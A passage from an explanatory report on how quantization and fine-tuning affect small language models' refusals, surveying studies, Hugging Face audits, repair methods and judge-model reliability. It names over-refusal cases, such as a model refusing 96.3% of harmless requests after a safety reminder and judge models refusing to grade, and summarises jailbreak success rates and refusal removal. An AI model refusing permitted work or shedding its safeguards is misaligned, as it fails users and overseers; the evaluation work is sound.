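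The results for Q4_K_M are more consistent. Kaya tested it on the two models that had shifted, each in the setting where the shift appeared. Compliance changed by −1.2 and +2.5 points, both within the range expected by chance. In Kadadekar's study, refusals, as scored by the judge model, changed by at most 2.73 points in each of the six Q4_K_M builds.

Kadadekar still rejected one of those six, the Phi-2 build. According to Banterhearts, the reason was an 11-point change in the build's truthfulness score, apparently upwards, rather than a loss of refusals. Banterhearts also reports that the truthfulness measure has little statistical power, so the rejection is weak evidence against Q4_K_M, although a build can change in ways that a count of refusals misses.

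On this evidence, Q4_K_M is the safest default among the 4-bit formats, but the two studies cover only seven models in total. Kaya's Q4_K_M builds didn't use an importance matrix, an option that guides the rounding with sample text, so a downloaded file with the same label may behave differently. Both studies relied heavily on judge models. Their main tests used single requests in English, so they are little guide to how a model handles a long conversation or a tenant who writes in Polish.

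### The choice of model can matter more

*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (Twagirayezu and Mitra, 2026) compared five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters at full precision and after GPTQ quantization to 8 and 4 bits. One test used 450 medical requests that a model should refuse on ethical grounds. At full precision, refusal rates ranged from 10.2% to 74.9%, a gap of almost 65 points. Compression lowered the refusal rate most for Qwen2.5-7B, which fell 6.6 points at 4 bits, from 37.3% to 30.7%.

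The two models with the lowest refusal rates, Meditron-7B and BioMistral-7B, had extra training on medical texts but none in following instructions or refusing. A clinic that chose either for its medical knowledge would get a model that complied with most of these requests. The exact rates are uncertain because the study counted refusals by keyword, which the authors think understated Meditron-7B's rate. That kind of error is unlikely to explain a 65-point gap.

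Qwen2.5-7B also shows that quality is an unreliable guide to safety. At 4 bits, its score on a broad medical exam fell only from 29.7% to 29.2%, the smallest drop among the models whose scores fell, yet it lost the most refusals. Its score on emergency cases also fell, from 0.289 to 0.212, but the test had only 19 such cases and the model graded its own answers.

Two builds with the same method and precision can also perform very differently, even though both would carry the same label. Twagirayezu and Mitra made a second 4-bit GPTQ build of Llama-3.1-8B, using medical exam questions instead of Wikipedia text as the sample. Its score on a four-option exam fell from 53.1% to 26.9%, close to guessing.

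### Comparing a build with its original

A small team can run a reduced version of Kaya's comparison. Kaya's study took about 108 hours on one Apple computer with 16 GB of memory, and checking a single build takes less time. If the original model is too large for the team's computer, the team can rent a bigger one, as Kadadekar did for $0.77 an hour. It could also use an 8-bit build as the reference, but the comparison would then miss any change already present at 8 bits.

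The tenants' charity might collect 100 requests that its assistant should refuse, such as forging a landlord's signature, and 100 harmless ones that could look suspicious, such as asking when a tenant may change the locks. Some should be in the languages its tenants use, and some should come late in a longer conversation. The charity would then run every prompt on both the original model and the compressed build, using the same program, instructions, length limit and other settings.

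Those settings include any compression of the model's working memory. Xu and colleagues found that one 8-bit memory setting in vLLM, a program for serving models, turned 30.3% of a Qwen model's refusals into compliance. A team that changed this setting between the two runs could easily mistake its effect for an effect of the build.

The charity also needs a control for chance. Many applications pick words partly at random, and a setting called "temperature" controls how much, so the same model can refuse a request once and comply the next time. Larsen, in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts through four models with 20 combinations of temperature and random seed, and the decision changed at least once on 18% to 28% of prompts. Prasad and Pal measured instability as high as 53% in a vulnerable model at a temperature of 1.0. If its application uses random sampling, the charity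 should run the original model twice and count the answers that change. If sampling is off, the second run would be identical, so an 8-bit build is a better control.

Someone should then mark each reply as a refusal or an answer without knowing which version wrote it. This is tedious but possible, since Kaya labelled 800 replies alone. Suppose the two versions get different marks on 15 of the 100 harmful requests. If the build lost nine refusals and gained six, the net loss is 3 points, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 60% of the time. If it lost 12 and gained three, the net loss is 9 points, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. The charity should take the second result seriously, particularly if the control run shows nothing similar. A test with 100 prompts will detect a shift as large as Llama-3.2-3B's but will usually miss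 one of 2 or 3 points.

If the build refuses fewer harmful requests than the original, or declines many harmless ones, the charity can try a different 4-bit build or an 8-bit one and repeat the test. None of Kaya's 8-bit builds showed a statistically significant change after correction for the number of tests. The charity should also check the original model's refusal rate, because a faithful copy of a model that refuses 37% of harmful requests will comply with the other 63%. It should run the comparison again before replacing the file.

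## Safety tests on publicly shared fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning deliberately changes a model's weights, rather than only rounding them as compression does. Many of the models on Hugging Face are derivatives, which are versions that someone has fine-tuned and shared. A medical derivative may suit a clinic better than the original model, but it may be less reliable at refusing harmful requests, and few people who share derivatives report having checked for this.

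### How harmless training data weakens refusals

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that training on ordinary, harmless datasets could weaken a model's refusals, though less than training on harmful ones. Researchers have since repeatedly found the same effect in newer models, and in 2026 they began to explain it.

A fine-tuned model might refuse less because it no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, or because it still distinguishes them and answers anyway. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, tested which explanation holds for 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. For each original model, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal state to score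 how harmful a request looks. They applied this probe unchanged to the fine-tuned versions.

The researchers applied the probe at the last token of the user's request and again at the last token before the answer begins (chat software inserts a few fixed tokens between the two). At the end of the request, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests as well as it had in the original model, even in a version that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, a median of 38% of the original separation remained in the 84 versions whose compliance had risen by at least 10 percentage points, compared with 87% in the others. A model can therefore carry the information that a request is harmful and still comply, although the probe can't show whether the model uses that information.

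Whether fine-tuning weakened refusals depended heavily on the type of training data. Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, weakened refusals in all 21 versions trained on it with low-rank adaptation in the main experiment. MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, did not weaken them in any model, and GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, weakened them in only one. But two runs that differed only in their random seed could differ by as much as 26 points, so a test of one fine-tuned model is a poor guide to another trained the same way.

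Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, instead tracked how weights change during training. They trained a model on harmful replies and recorded the direction in which its weights moved. When they trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples, its weights drifted in the same direction. The model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 while the weights drifted fastest, then dropped below 1 as the drift slowed, so the weights can apparently move some distance before the model's refusals collapse. They also scored each training example by how far it pushes the weights in the harmful direction, which could help a developer leave out the riskiest examples.

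### An audit of models shared on Hugging Face

Most of these experiments used models that the researchers had fine-tuned themselves. In *Safety Direction Adapter* (November 2026), Han and Takahashi audited models that other people had shared. Both work at NICT, Japan's national institute for information and communications technology.

Han and Takahashi collected 2,688 derivatives of four popular models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. They narrowed these to 1,298 with a keyword search for terms about fine-tuning and safety, then used a judge model to review the documentation of each. They picked a varied set by hand from the better-documented ones and kept two families for testing, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. The averages therefore describe this selection and not Hugging Face as a whole.

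The selection also includes models that are unsuitable for any clinic. One developer deliberately removed a model's refusals, and another trained a model on harmful replies. One of the eight models counted as Llama derivatives is actually the base model, which had no instruction training.

The audit used 15 public benchmarks with 12,538 prompts, grouped into four axes. Five benchmarks measure safety (whether the model complies with harmful requests), five measure cyber misuse, three over-refusal and two general ability. Each axis score is the plain average of its benchmarks on a scale from 0 to 100. Higher is better on every axis, so a high over-refusal score means the model rarely declines harmless requests. The table shows how many points selected derivatives scored above or below their instruction-trained originals.

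| Model | Safety | Cyber misuse | Over-refusal | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base model, no instruction training | −17.5 | −34.5 | +3.5 | −13.5 |
| Llama, trained on a content-safety dataset | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 | −12.5 |
| Llama, refusals removed on purpose | −1.9 | +0.7 | −2.0 | −1.9 |
| Llama, trained to follow instructions (Vikhr) | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 | −5.4 |
| **Average of eight Llama models** | −4.9 | −4.8 | +2.6 | −9.5 |
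| Qwen, trained for programming | −13.5 | −15.8 | −9.0 | −16.9 |
| Qwen, trained for tool calling | +18.5 | +8.2 | −29.7 | −0.6 |
| **Average of four Qwen models** | +0.7 | −2.3 | −20.1 | −9.2 |

Two models account for about four fifths of the Llama group's total safety loss. Without the base model, the average loss falls from 4.9 points to 3.1. The Qwen group had no average safety loss, but only because one model's large gain cancels another's large loss. The model that gained also refused many more harmless requests.

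The worst true derivative was trained on a content-safety dataset, and its documentation mentions safety. Such datasets often contain harmful replies as labelled examples, which a model can learn to imitate. Wang and colleagues used the unsafe part of a dataset from the same series to train one of their deliberately harmful models. Vikhr improved, although its documentation has no safety note. Han and Takahashi conclude that safety notes are a poor guide to how a model behaves.

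The model without refusals should have scored far below the original on safety, but it lost only 1.9 points, which casts doubt on the measurements. The grading may partly explain this. Three judge models voted on each reply, and in a check of about 276,000 replies, all three agreed on only 22.4%. The judges counted some replies as harmful even though they opened with an apology and a refusal. Every model also received instructions to refuse unsafe requests, which may have hidden some differences. The audit is good evidence that derivatives of the same original vary widely, but any one model's exact score is uncertain.

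### A repair taken from the original model

Han and Takahashi also developed a repair for derivatives whose training data is unavailable. They run harmful and harmless prompts through the original model, record its internal state just before the answer begins, and calculate the average difference between the two groups. They use this difference to make a small add-on to the weights that strengthens the original's tendency to refuse. The add-on has the same form as a low-rank adaptation with *r* = 1 but requires no training. The calculation takes a minute or two on one data-centre processor. The same add-on fits every derivative of that original, and a team can remove it later.

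The add-on acts where Cao and colleagues found the separation shrinking. It raised the Llama group's average safety score from 50.9 to 59.3, above the original's 55.8, and left general ability unchanged. The group's over-refusal score fell by 2.1 points. In the Qwen group, safety rose by 3.5 points and the over-refusal score fell by 1.9.

Despite these overall results, three of the eight Llama models, including Vikhr, ended up with a lower average across the four axes. In derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B, a size a clinic is more likely to use, safety rose by only 1.3 points while the over-refusal score fell by 4.4. Using a single judge sometimes turned the smaller models' safety gain into a loss, so the choice of judge matters here too. Han and Takahashi built the add-on from prompts in the same benchmarks they used to score it, and did not try jailbreaks designed to defeat it. They advise measuring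 a model with and without the add-on before any high-stakes release. They also plan a misuse review before publishing the add-ons, because someone could adapt the method to weaken refusals.

### SafeTune, a library for the developer who did the fine-tuning

A developer who still has the training data has more options. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeTune, a library that the company Lexsi Labs released in September 2026. SafeTune can patch the finished weights, repeat the fine-tuning with a safeguard, train the model away from harmful content, or adjust the model's internal state while it runs. The same tests measure the model's refusals and ability before and after each repair.

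The team fine-tuned four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on harmless data, in 16 combinations of model and subject. In 15 of the 16, the model's average refusal rate across seven benchmarks fell. Maths data lowered the rate by at most 5.6 percentage points, while general instructions lowered it by 26 to 44 points. Programming data cut Llama-3.2-3B's rate from 78.1% to 13.6% but left Qwen3-4B's almost unchanged.

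In one case study, the team trained Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. The model's refusal rate on HarmBench, a commonly used set of harmful requests, fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, and it began to explain how to make illegal substances. Its score on medical exam questions fell only slightly, from 52.5% to 50.6%.

One repair uses simple arithmetic on the weights:

*θ*<sub>repaired</sub> = *θ*<sub>fine-tuned</sub> + *α*(*θ*<sub>aligned</sub> − *θ*<sub>base</sub>)

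Here *θ* stands for all of a model's weights, the difference in brackets is the change that safety training made to a reference model, and *α* sets how much of that change to add. With *α* at 0.2, the patch raised the refusal rate to 72.0% in about three seconds of computing, and the model scored 50.0% on the exam. At full strength, the patch badly damaged the model, which refused only 13.5% of harmful requests and scored 20.7% on the exam. SafeMerge, a more selective patch, also reached a 72.0% refusal rate, with a higher exam score of 53.1%. The best patches therefore recovered only about half of the lost refusals.

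Repeating the fine-tuning with a safeguard can work better than patching the model. After Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on legal text, a patch raised its average refusal rate on harmful requests from 51.9% to 72.8%, while the repeated fine-tuning raised it to 93.6%, above the original model's 80.3%. These averages don't measure whether the repaired model also refuses more harmless requests, so SafeTune reports over-refusal separately.

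A clinic with a downloaded model could use only some of these methods, because others involve repeating the fine-tuning, which requires the original data. Seth and colleagues based their guide to choosing a repair on models they had fine-tuned themselves, and they don't know whether it works for models fine-tuned by others. The licence allows free use for research, education and audits, but commercial use, including by a private clinic, requires a separate agreement.

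### When the test gives the wrong answer

Researchers at Canada's National Research Council argue that many such results depend on how the tester measures safety (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*). They fine-tuned four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on five harmless datasets, then gave the models 1,840 harmful requests from four benchmarks.

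Their clearest example is Qwen3-4B after training on school science questions with one-letter answers. The model often replied to harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard, a model trained to detect unsafe text, labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. The measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27.0% to 48.7% because the model had become worse at conversation, not more dangerous. After training on maths problems with full written solutions, the same model's rate fell to 8.5%.

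Benchmarks can disagree as well. After maths training, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another. Seth and colleagues found that a medical version of Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of HarmBench requests but only 22.1% of those in AdvBench, another widely used set. Two judges can also measure different things. If a reply explains why a request is dangerous and suggests a helpline, one judge may count it as compliance and another as safe. For Llama-3.2-1B, one judge found fewer harmful replies as training continued, while the other found more compliance.

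Training length may explain some of the disagreement between studies. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety generally worsened in the first one or two passes through the data and then improved. Both Cao and colleagues and Seth and colleagues trained for about one pass, so their models' safety may have been near its worst.

This objection weakens any claim that fine-tuning lowers safety scores by a fixed number of points. It doesn't explain the whole effect, because Cao and colleagues counted incoherent replies separately, and their two judges agreed 98.7% of the time on whether the model had complied. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend that testers measure coherence, using perplexity, whenever they measure safety, and that they rewrite harmful requests in the format of the fine-tuned task. A small team can check coherence by reading the replies.

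### Medical models

Medical fine-tuning has no consistent effect on safety. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) compared 14 medical models with their general counterparts in a simulated patient room. Each model controlled a robot and received 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm. Seven medical models broke medical ethics less often than their counterparts and seven did not, and the average difference could be due to chance. Google's MedGemma did worse than its counterpart at 4 billion parameters and better at 27 billion.

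Other researchers have found harm from medical fine-tuning by testing behavior other than refusals. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), a medically fine-tuned Qwen3-8B did worse than the original model on all six measures, including handling contradictions, keeping priorities straight and treating demographic groups fairly. A clinic that tested only whether the model declines dangerous requests could easily miss these faults.

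The format of the training data may matter more than its subject. Cao and colleagues found no drop in refusals after training on medical exam questions, whereas Seth and colleagues found a large drop after training on conversations with patients. This explanation is tentative because the two teams used different models and tests, but it fits Cao's wider finding that training on conversational instructions does more damage than training on narrow tasks. Models with no instruction training are riskier still, as the low refusal rates of Meditron-7B and BioMistral-7B showed.

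Original models may also be unsafe for medical use. *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment* (2025) includes an example of four general models tending to accept a request that was dangerous in a healthcare setting. Adding a safety reminder to a model's instructions can make it refuse harmless requests. When Nakao and Takemoto tried this, MedGemma 4B went from refusing 7.0% of harmless requests to refusing 96.3%.

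### A clinic chooses a shared model

Suppose a clinic wants a local assistant to draft replies to patients' messages for a nurse to check before sending. The clinic finds a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned for medical use, with a model card, the page where a developer describes a model. The card lists the original model, the training method, the licence and a score on medical exam questions. Its only statement about safety is that the model does not replace a doctor.

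Publicly shared models often come with little safety documentation. In a sample of 100 model cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that over 90% described the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, while safety testing was often mentioned but rarely described in detail. Of the 1,298 derivatives that NICT's judge model screened, 362 had documented training data and 147 had documented safety intentions or measures. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) found a safety risk assessment for 9.76% of about 98,000 models. That figure may be too low, because the software found no statement of intended use for any model, which suggests that it missed some entries.

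The clinic therefore doesn't know whether the derivative refuses less than the original, whether it refuses harmless questions more often, or exactly which conversations it was trained on. The clinic can't learn any of this from Meta's tests of the original. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a safety card that would apply to one release and require new tests after any further fine-tuning.

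The clinic can still use the card to rule a model out. It should reject a derivative if the developer removed refusals on purpose, built it on a base model without instruction training, or issued it under a licence that forbids the clinic's use. Next, a nurse could give the model 20 ordinary messages and read the drafts. If it answers with single letters or repeats stock sentences, the clinic should reject it, because any refusal score would be of little use.

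The main test is to compare the fine-tuned model with the original, as the tenants' charity did with its compressed build. A clinician marks the replies without knowing which model wrote them. The clinic might write 100 requests that the assistant should decline, such as forging a prescription or revealing a relative's test results, and 100 harmless ones that sound alarming, such as how much paracetamol is dangerous for a toddler. It should also include 50 past messages with known good answers, some of them containing contradictory details, to check that the fine-tuned model is better enough at the clinic's work to justify any added risk.

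A public test such as PatientSafetyBench can supply more prompts. In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), a judge model scored replies to its prompts and agreed with clinicians on 88.8% of a sample. With that level of agreement, a judge model is useful for sorting replies, but a clinician should still read the ones that matter most.

Suppose the original declines 82 of the 100 harmful requests and the derivative declines 66, losing 19 of the original's refusals and adding three new ones. A split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand trials. If the derivative also handles the 50 past messages no better than the original, the clinic should reject it and use the original. The derivative could easily fail to do better, since fine-tuning on consultations did not improve the model's exam score in Seth and colleagues' case study.

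If the derivative is clearly better at the work than the original model, a repair may be worthwhile. The clinic should first ask the developer, who may be able to repeat the training with a safeguard. Otherwise, someone with the skill can try a patch, starting at low strength, though altering a model can create legal duties. The clinic then has to repeat all the tests, with some new prompts. It should accept the repaired model only if most of the lost refusals return, harmless questions still get answers, and its drafts are still better than the original's.

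If the fine-tuned model refuses about as often as the original and writes better drafts, the clinic can use it without repair. Before that, the clinician should read the replies to the 18 harmful requests that even the original answered. The final test should use the compressed version that the clinic will run, because compression after fine-tuning can change refusals again.

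## What standard safety benchmarks show about 26 small models

Comparing an altered model with its original helps only if the original is a sensible choice. The obvious way to choose is by score on a safety benchmark, which is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for grading the answers. Small models' scores vary widely, partly because the models differ in safety and partly because researchers designed most of the tests for larger models.

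### Many small models comply with harmful requests

In *Beyond the Tip of Efficiency*, Yi, Cong and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models with fewer than 4 billion parameters on five sets of plainly harmful questions. Ten models complied with less than 15% of the questions. MobiLlama-1B complied with 21.0%, MobileLlama-1.4B with 30.8% and TinyLlama-1.1B with 63.8%. A low compliance rate on plain questions did not guarantee resistance to jailbreaks. Qwen2.5-3B complied with 0.8% of the plain questions but 50.4% of the disguised ones, averaged over five jailbreak methods.

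In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested 59 models with between 135 million and 5 billion parameters. They put 70 harmful questions to each model in 12 ways, including asking directly. The average success rate was above 40% for 61.0% of the models. When asked directly, 37.3% of the models (22 of 59) complied more than half the time.

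These rates depend heavily on the questions and the grader. Llama-3.2-1B complied with 2.0% of plain questions in the study by Yi and colleagues and 21.4% in the study by Wang and colleagues, whose questions also covered areas such as financial advice and government decisions. Among the 59 models, parameter count was almost unrelated to the average success rate, although models trained on more text tended to resist plain requests better.

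Both teams noticed that some of the least safe models seemed to resist jailbreaks unusually well. TinyLlama's compliance fell from 63.8% on plain questions to 35.2% on disguised ones. When Yi and colleagues read the replies, they found that TinyLlama and two similar models often produced meaningless phrases, which the judge model had classed as harmless. Wang and colleagues scored how relevant each reply was to the request. The model families that appeared to resist complex jailbreaks best gave the least relevant replies, because they had failed to understand the question.

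Keyword counts, which missed most of Mistral-7B's refusals, make the opposite mistake with off-topic replies. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with several types of disguised request in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. For one type, the success rate was 96.0% by keyword count and 2.7% according to a judge model. Of 50 replies checked from one model, 31 only restated the request.

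### Half marks for a garbled answer

Some benchmarks put such replies in a separate category. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026) examined how well this works for small models by running 26 models of 124 million to 4 billion parameters through five benchmark suites, a total of 741,312 model-prompt evaluations.

| Suite | Prompts per model | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| SALAD-Bench | 21,318 | Unsafe requests across a wide range of categories |
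| AirBench 2024 | 5,694 | Requests that breach regulations or company policies |
| BBQ | 1,000 | Multiple-choice questions that test for social bias |
| HarmBench | 400 | Harmful requests of four types |
| Simple Safety Tests | 100 | Short, obviously unsafe requests |

They ran every suite except SALAD-Bench with Stanford's *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), a system meant to make safety scores comparable. BBQ has right and wrong answers, but in the other HELM suites a judge model gives each reply 0 if harmful, 1 if safe and 0.5 if neither. A model's score is the average, so a higher score should mean a safer model. The ambiguity rate is the share of replies that get 0.5.

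HarmBench gives 0.5 to a reply that neither complies nor explicitly refuses. A model that responds to a request for a fraudulent email by repeating the word "email" forty times therefore correctly scores 0.5. But when the software averages the scores, it counts this meaningless reply as half a refusal, even though the reply gives no evidence of how the model would behave if it had understood the request. This has little effect when 2% of replies are ambiguous, but it can determine the result when half of them are.

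Shaik and colleagues used two judge models to grade replies from 16 of the 26 models on two suites, HarmBench and Simple Safety Tests. One judge, GPT-4o, marked 55% of the HarmBench replies as ambiguous, compared with 6% on Simple Safety Tests. The average HarmBench rate across all 26 models is also about 55%, with a range from 10% to 92%. The table shows HarmBench results for eight of the models.

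| Model | Harmful | Ambiguous | Safe | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (124M) | 1% | 86% | 13% | 0.56 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 12% | 74% | 14% | 0.51 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 30% | 55% | 14% | 0.42 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 36% | 44% | 20% | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 22% | 30% | 48% | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13% | 10% | 77% | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22% | 18% | 59% | 0.69 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1% | 26% | 73% | 0.86 |

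GPT-2 Small was released in 2019 and was not trained to refuse requests. It still scored 0.56, higher than the 0.40 for Grok-4 and the 0.47 for DeepSeek's R1 that the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed for the same suite. GPT-2 Small scores well mainly because it seldom gives a coherent answer to anything. The grading was also not identical, because HELM's own results average two judges.

The smallest of the three SmolLM2 models has the best score, but this kind of score hides how many of its replies are ambiguous. From the smallest model to the largest, the share of ambiguous replies falls by 30 percentage points, while the share of harmful replies rises by 24 points and the share of safe ones by 6. As the models became better at answering, they mostly answered harmful requests. In the Qwen2.5 family, by contrast, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave fewer ambiguous replies than the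 smaller one and many more refusals. A high ambiguity rate therefore doesn't predict whether a more capable model from the same maker would refuse harmful requests or answer them.

Each judge rated nearly half of the 16 models' replies on Simple Safety Tests as harmful. On HarmBench, one judge rated 7% as harmful and the other 16%. The requests in Simple Safety Tests are short enough for a weak model to follow, so more of the model's replies can do harm.

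Shaik and colleagues also tested whether ambiguity comes from poor writing. They measured properties of each prompt and reply, such as length, fluency and how closely the reply matched the request, and used them to train classifiers to predict which replies a judge would mark as ambiguous. Classifiers trained on 20 models predicted the marks for six others with 81% accuracy on AirBench and 83% on HarmBench. Much of what looks like a middle level of safety can therefore be predicted from how hard the prompt is and how badly the model writes.

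### Rankings that depend on the arithmetic

How garbled replies are scored can affect which of two models looks safer to a team choosing between them. Suppose model A refuses 40 of 100 harmful requests and garbles 60, while model B refuses 75 and complies with 25. If garbled replies get half marks, A scores (40 + 30)/100 = 0.70 and B scores 0.75, so B looks slightly safer. Other ways of scoring the same replies give different results.

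| Treatment of garbled replies | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half marks | 0.70 | 0.75 | B |
| Count as safe | 1.00 | 0.75 | A |
| Count as harmful | 0.40 | 0.75 | B |
| Leave out | 1.00 | 0.75 | A |

A ranks above B only if a garbled reply is scored above about 0.58. Their order depends on that choice of score, and there is no obvious reason to prefer 0.5 to 0.6.

Real rankings change just as much depending on how ambiguous replies are counted. On HarmBench, Qwen2.5-1.5B ranks first of the 26 models if they count as harmful and eighteenth if they count as safe. Switching from the first count to the second moves GPT-2 Small from near the bottom to a six-way tie for first. Among the 16 models assessed by two judges, a model's best and worst ranks on HarmBench differed by an average of 7.4 places with GPT-4o's judgments and 4.5 with the other judge's. On Simple Safety Tests,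 the average difference was about one place with either judge.

Shaik and colleagues suggest publishing an adjusted score next to the raw one:

*S*<sub>adjusted</sub> = *S*<sub>raw</sub> × (1 − ambiguity rate)

For model A this gives 0.70 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.28. Model B has no ambiguous replies, so its score stays at 0.75. A's score drops sharply because most of its replies are ambiguous and provide little evidence about its safety.

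The adjusted score is a diagnostic, not a measure of safety, as its inventors acknowledge. A hypothetical model C that refuses 45 requests and gives harmful answers to the other 55 has an adjusted score of 0.45, well above A's 0.28, although A gave no harmful answers. Among the real models, H2O-Danube2-1.8B complied with 51% of HarmBench requests and climbed 14 places after the adjustment, while OPT-125M complied with 1% and fell 10 places. A team that picked its model by adjusted score could end up with a fluent one that helps with half of what it should refuse. The separate rates of harmful, ambiguous and safe responses are more informative than either score and fit on one line.

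### How far to trust a judge model

All these numbers depend on judge models. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B gave the same mark to 75% of HarmBench replies and 81% of Simple Safety replies. On HarmBench, most disagreements were over whether a reply was ambiguous, and only 4% of replies got directly contradictory marks.

In nearly all of that 4%, Llama labeled a reply harmful and GPT-4o labeled it safe. This happened 261 times, and the reverse happened twice. Over the whole suite of 6,400 replies, GPT-4o labeled 432 harmful and Llama labeled 997, more than twice as many, even though the two judges agreed on three quarters of the replies. Shaik and colleagues describe judging on Simple Safety Tests as more stable. That is true of the rankings, and the judges' totals were close, but they contradicted each other on 11% of individual replies.

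Two judges can agree and both be wrong, so their verdicts need to be checked against human ones. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six automated evaluators on replies that humans had labelled. The best evaluator, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and checks the reply against each, matched the human label on 92.3% of 400 replies.

The evaluators did worse when Mu tested them on 330 replies that included no outright refusals. One evaluator classified 85.5% of the replies correctly, but only 64.7% of those it marked as successful jailbreaks were successes according to the human labels. Small models produce many replies that are neither refusals nor clear answers. Mu's test included no replies from models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, so the error rate on garbled text from a 1-billion-parameter model is unknown.

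With a clear rubric and readable replies, a good judge model can agree with human raters about as often as they agree with each other. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, reports that a judge model matched human raters on 86.7% of comparisons, while the raters matched each other on 88.9%. *Chain of Risk* (2026) reports a similar result on 80 samples.

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six models judge the safety of replies to about 350 questions. The judges were fairly reliable on overt harm such as violence, but much less so on advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give it, but the other judges did not. The judges had no reference answers to check the advice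 against.

Some judge models also refuse to grade certain replies. Kaiyom and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge on an especially harmful set of replies and got usable grades for only 72.8% of them, mainly because of refusals. A small team that drops ungraded replies without counting them may leave the most harmful ones out of its results.

### Is a model too weak to answer safe enough?

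Someone could object that this ambiguity doesn't matter. If a model gives garbled answers to 60 out of 100 harmful requests, the people who made those 60 requests didn't get the help they wanted, and the reason makes no difference to the people who might have been harmed.

This is partly right for deliberate misuse. Wang and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks of weaker models often produced repetitive text with little practical detail. One TinyLlama model, asked how to hurt people, repeated generic phrases about sharp objects, and an attacker would learn more from a search engine.

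But inability protects only against prompts a model can't understand. MobiLlama-1B complied with 8.6% of requests in the study's one multi-turn jailbreak and with 64.3% when the researchers asked directly. Its good result on complicated prompts was therefore a poor guide to how it would respond to simple ones, which ordinary users are more likely to type.

Small models can also be capable of giving harmful answers. *LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark based on US criminal law, found that Gemma-2B's low harm scores came mostly from real refusals (62.9% to 92.4%, depending on the type of prompt) rather than from weakness. When its safeguards failed, the model could give structured instructions about as specific as those of larger models. A team can also lose the protection of a weak model by upgrading. A charity that replaced SmolLM2-135M with the 1.7-billion-parameter version to get better letters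 would be using a model that gives roughly three times as many harmful replies on HarmBench.

A more serious problem for this reply is wrong advice, which weaker models give more often. A tenant who asks how long they have to contest an eviction could lose their home if the model gives a fluent but wrong answer. HarmBench doesn't measure whether models answer such questions correctly, because it contains only requests that a model should refuse.

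Tool calling is the other exception, since even a weak model can send an email to the wrong person. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate phones, counts unsafe actions separately from failures to do anything useful, and attributes some of the agents' apparent safety to inability. In *SABER* (2026), a test of coding agents, DeepSeek-V3 failed to find a workable path in 26.1% of cases and its successor, V3.2, in 13.8%, but V3.2 had a higher rate of harmful outcomes (79.6% compared with 72.4%). Those models are very large, so the figures don't apply to models that run on a laptop, but the distinction between safety and inability applies to any assistant with access to a mailbox.

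### Older models and no human labels

The headline ambiguity rate of 55% overstates the problem for a team choosing a model today. Six of the 26 models belong to the GPT-2 and OPT families, which were released in 2019 and 2022 and were not trained to follow instructions. They averaged 79% on HarmBench. For the Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models, which are much closer to what people run locally, the rate was between 10% and 30%. That is high enough to change the order of models with close scores, but the test still has some value.

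None of the 26 models dates from 2026. According to Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the newer Gemma models, including the small versions E2B and E4B, improved on earlier ones in every category of content safety while rarely refusing without good reason. These are Google's own tests, and they don't show how many replies an outside judge would find ambiguous.

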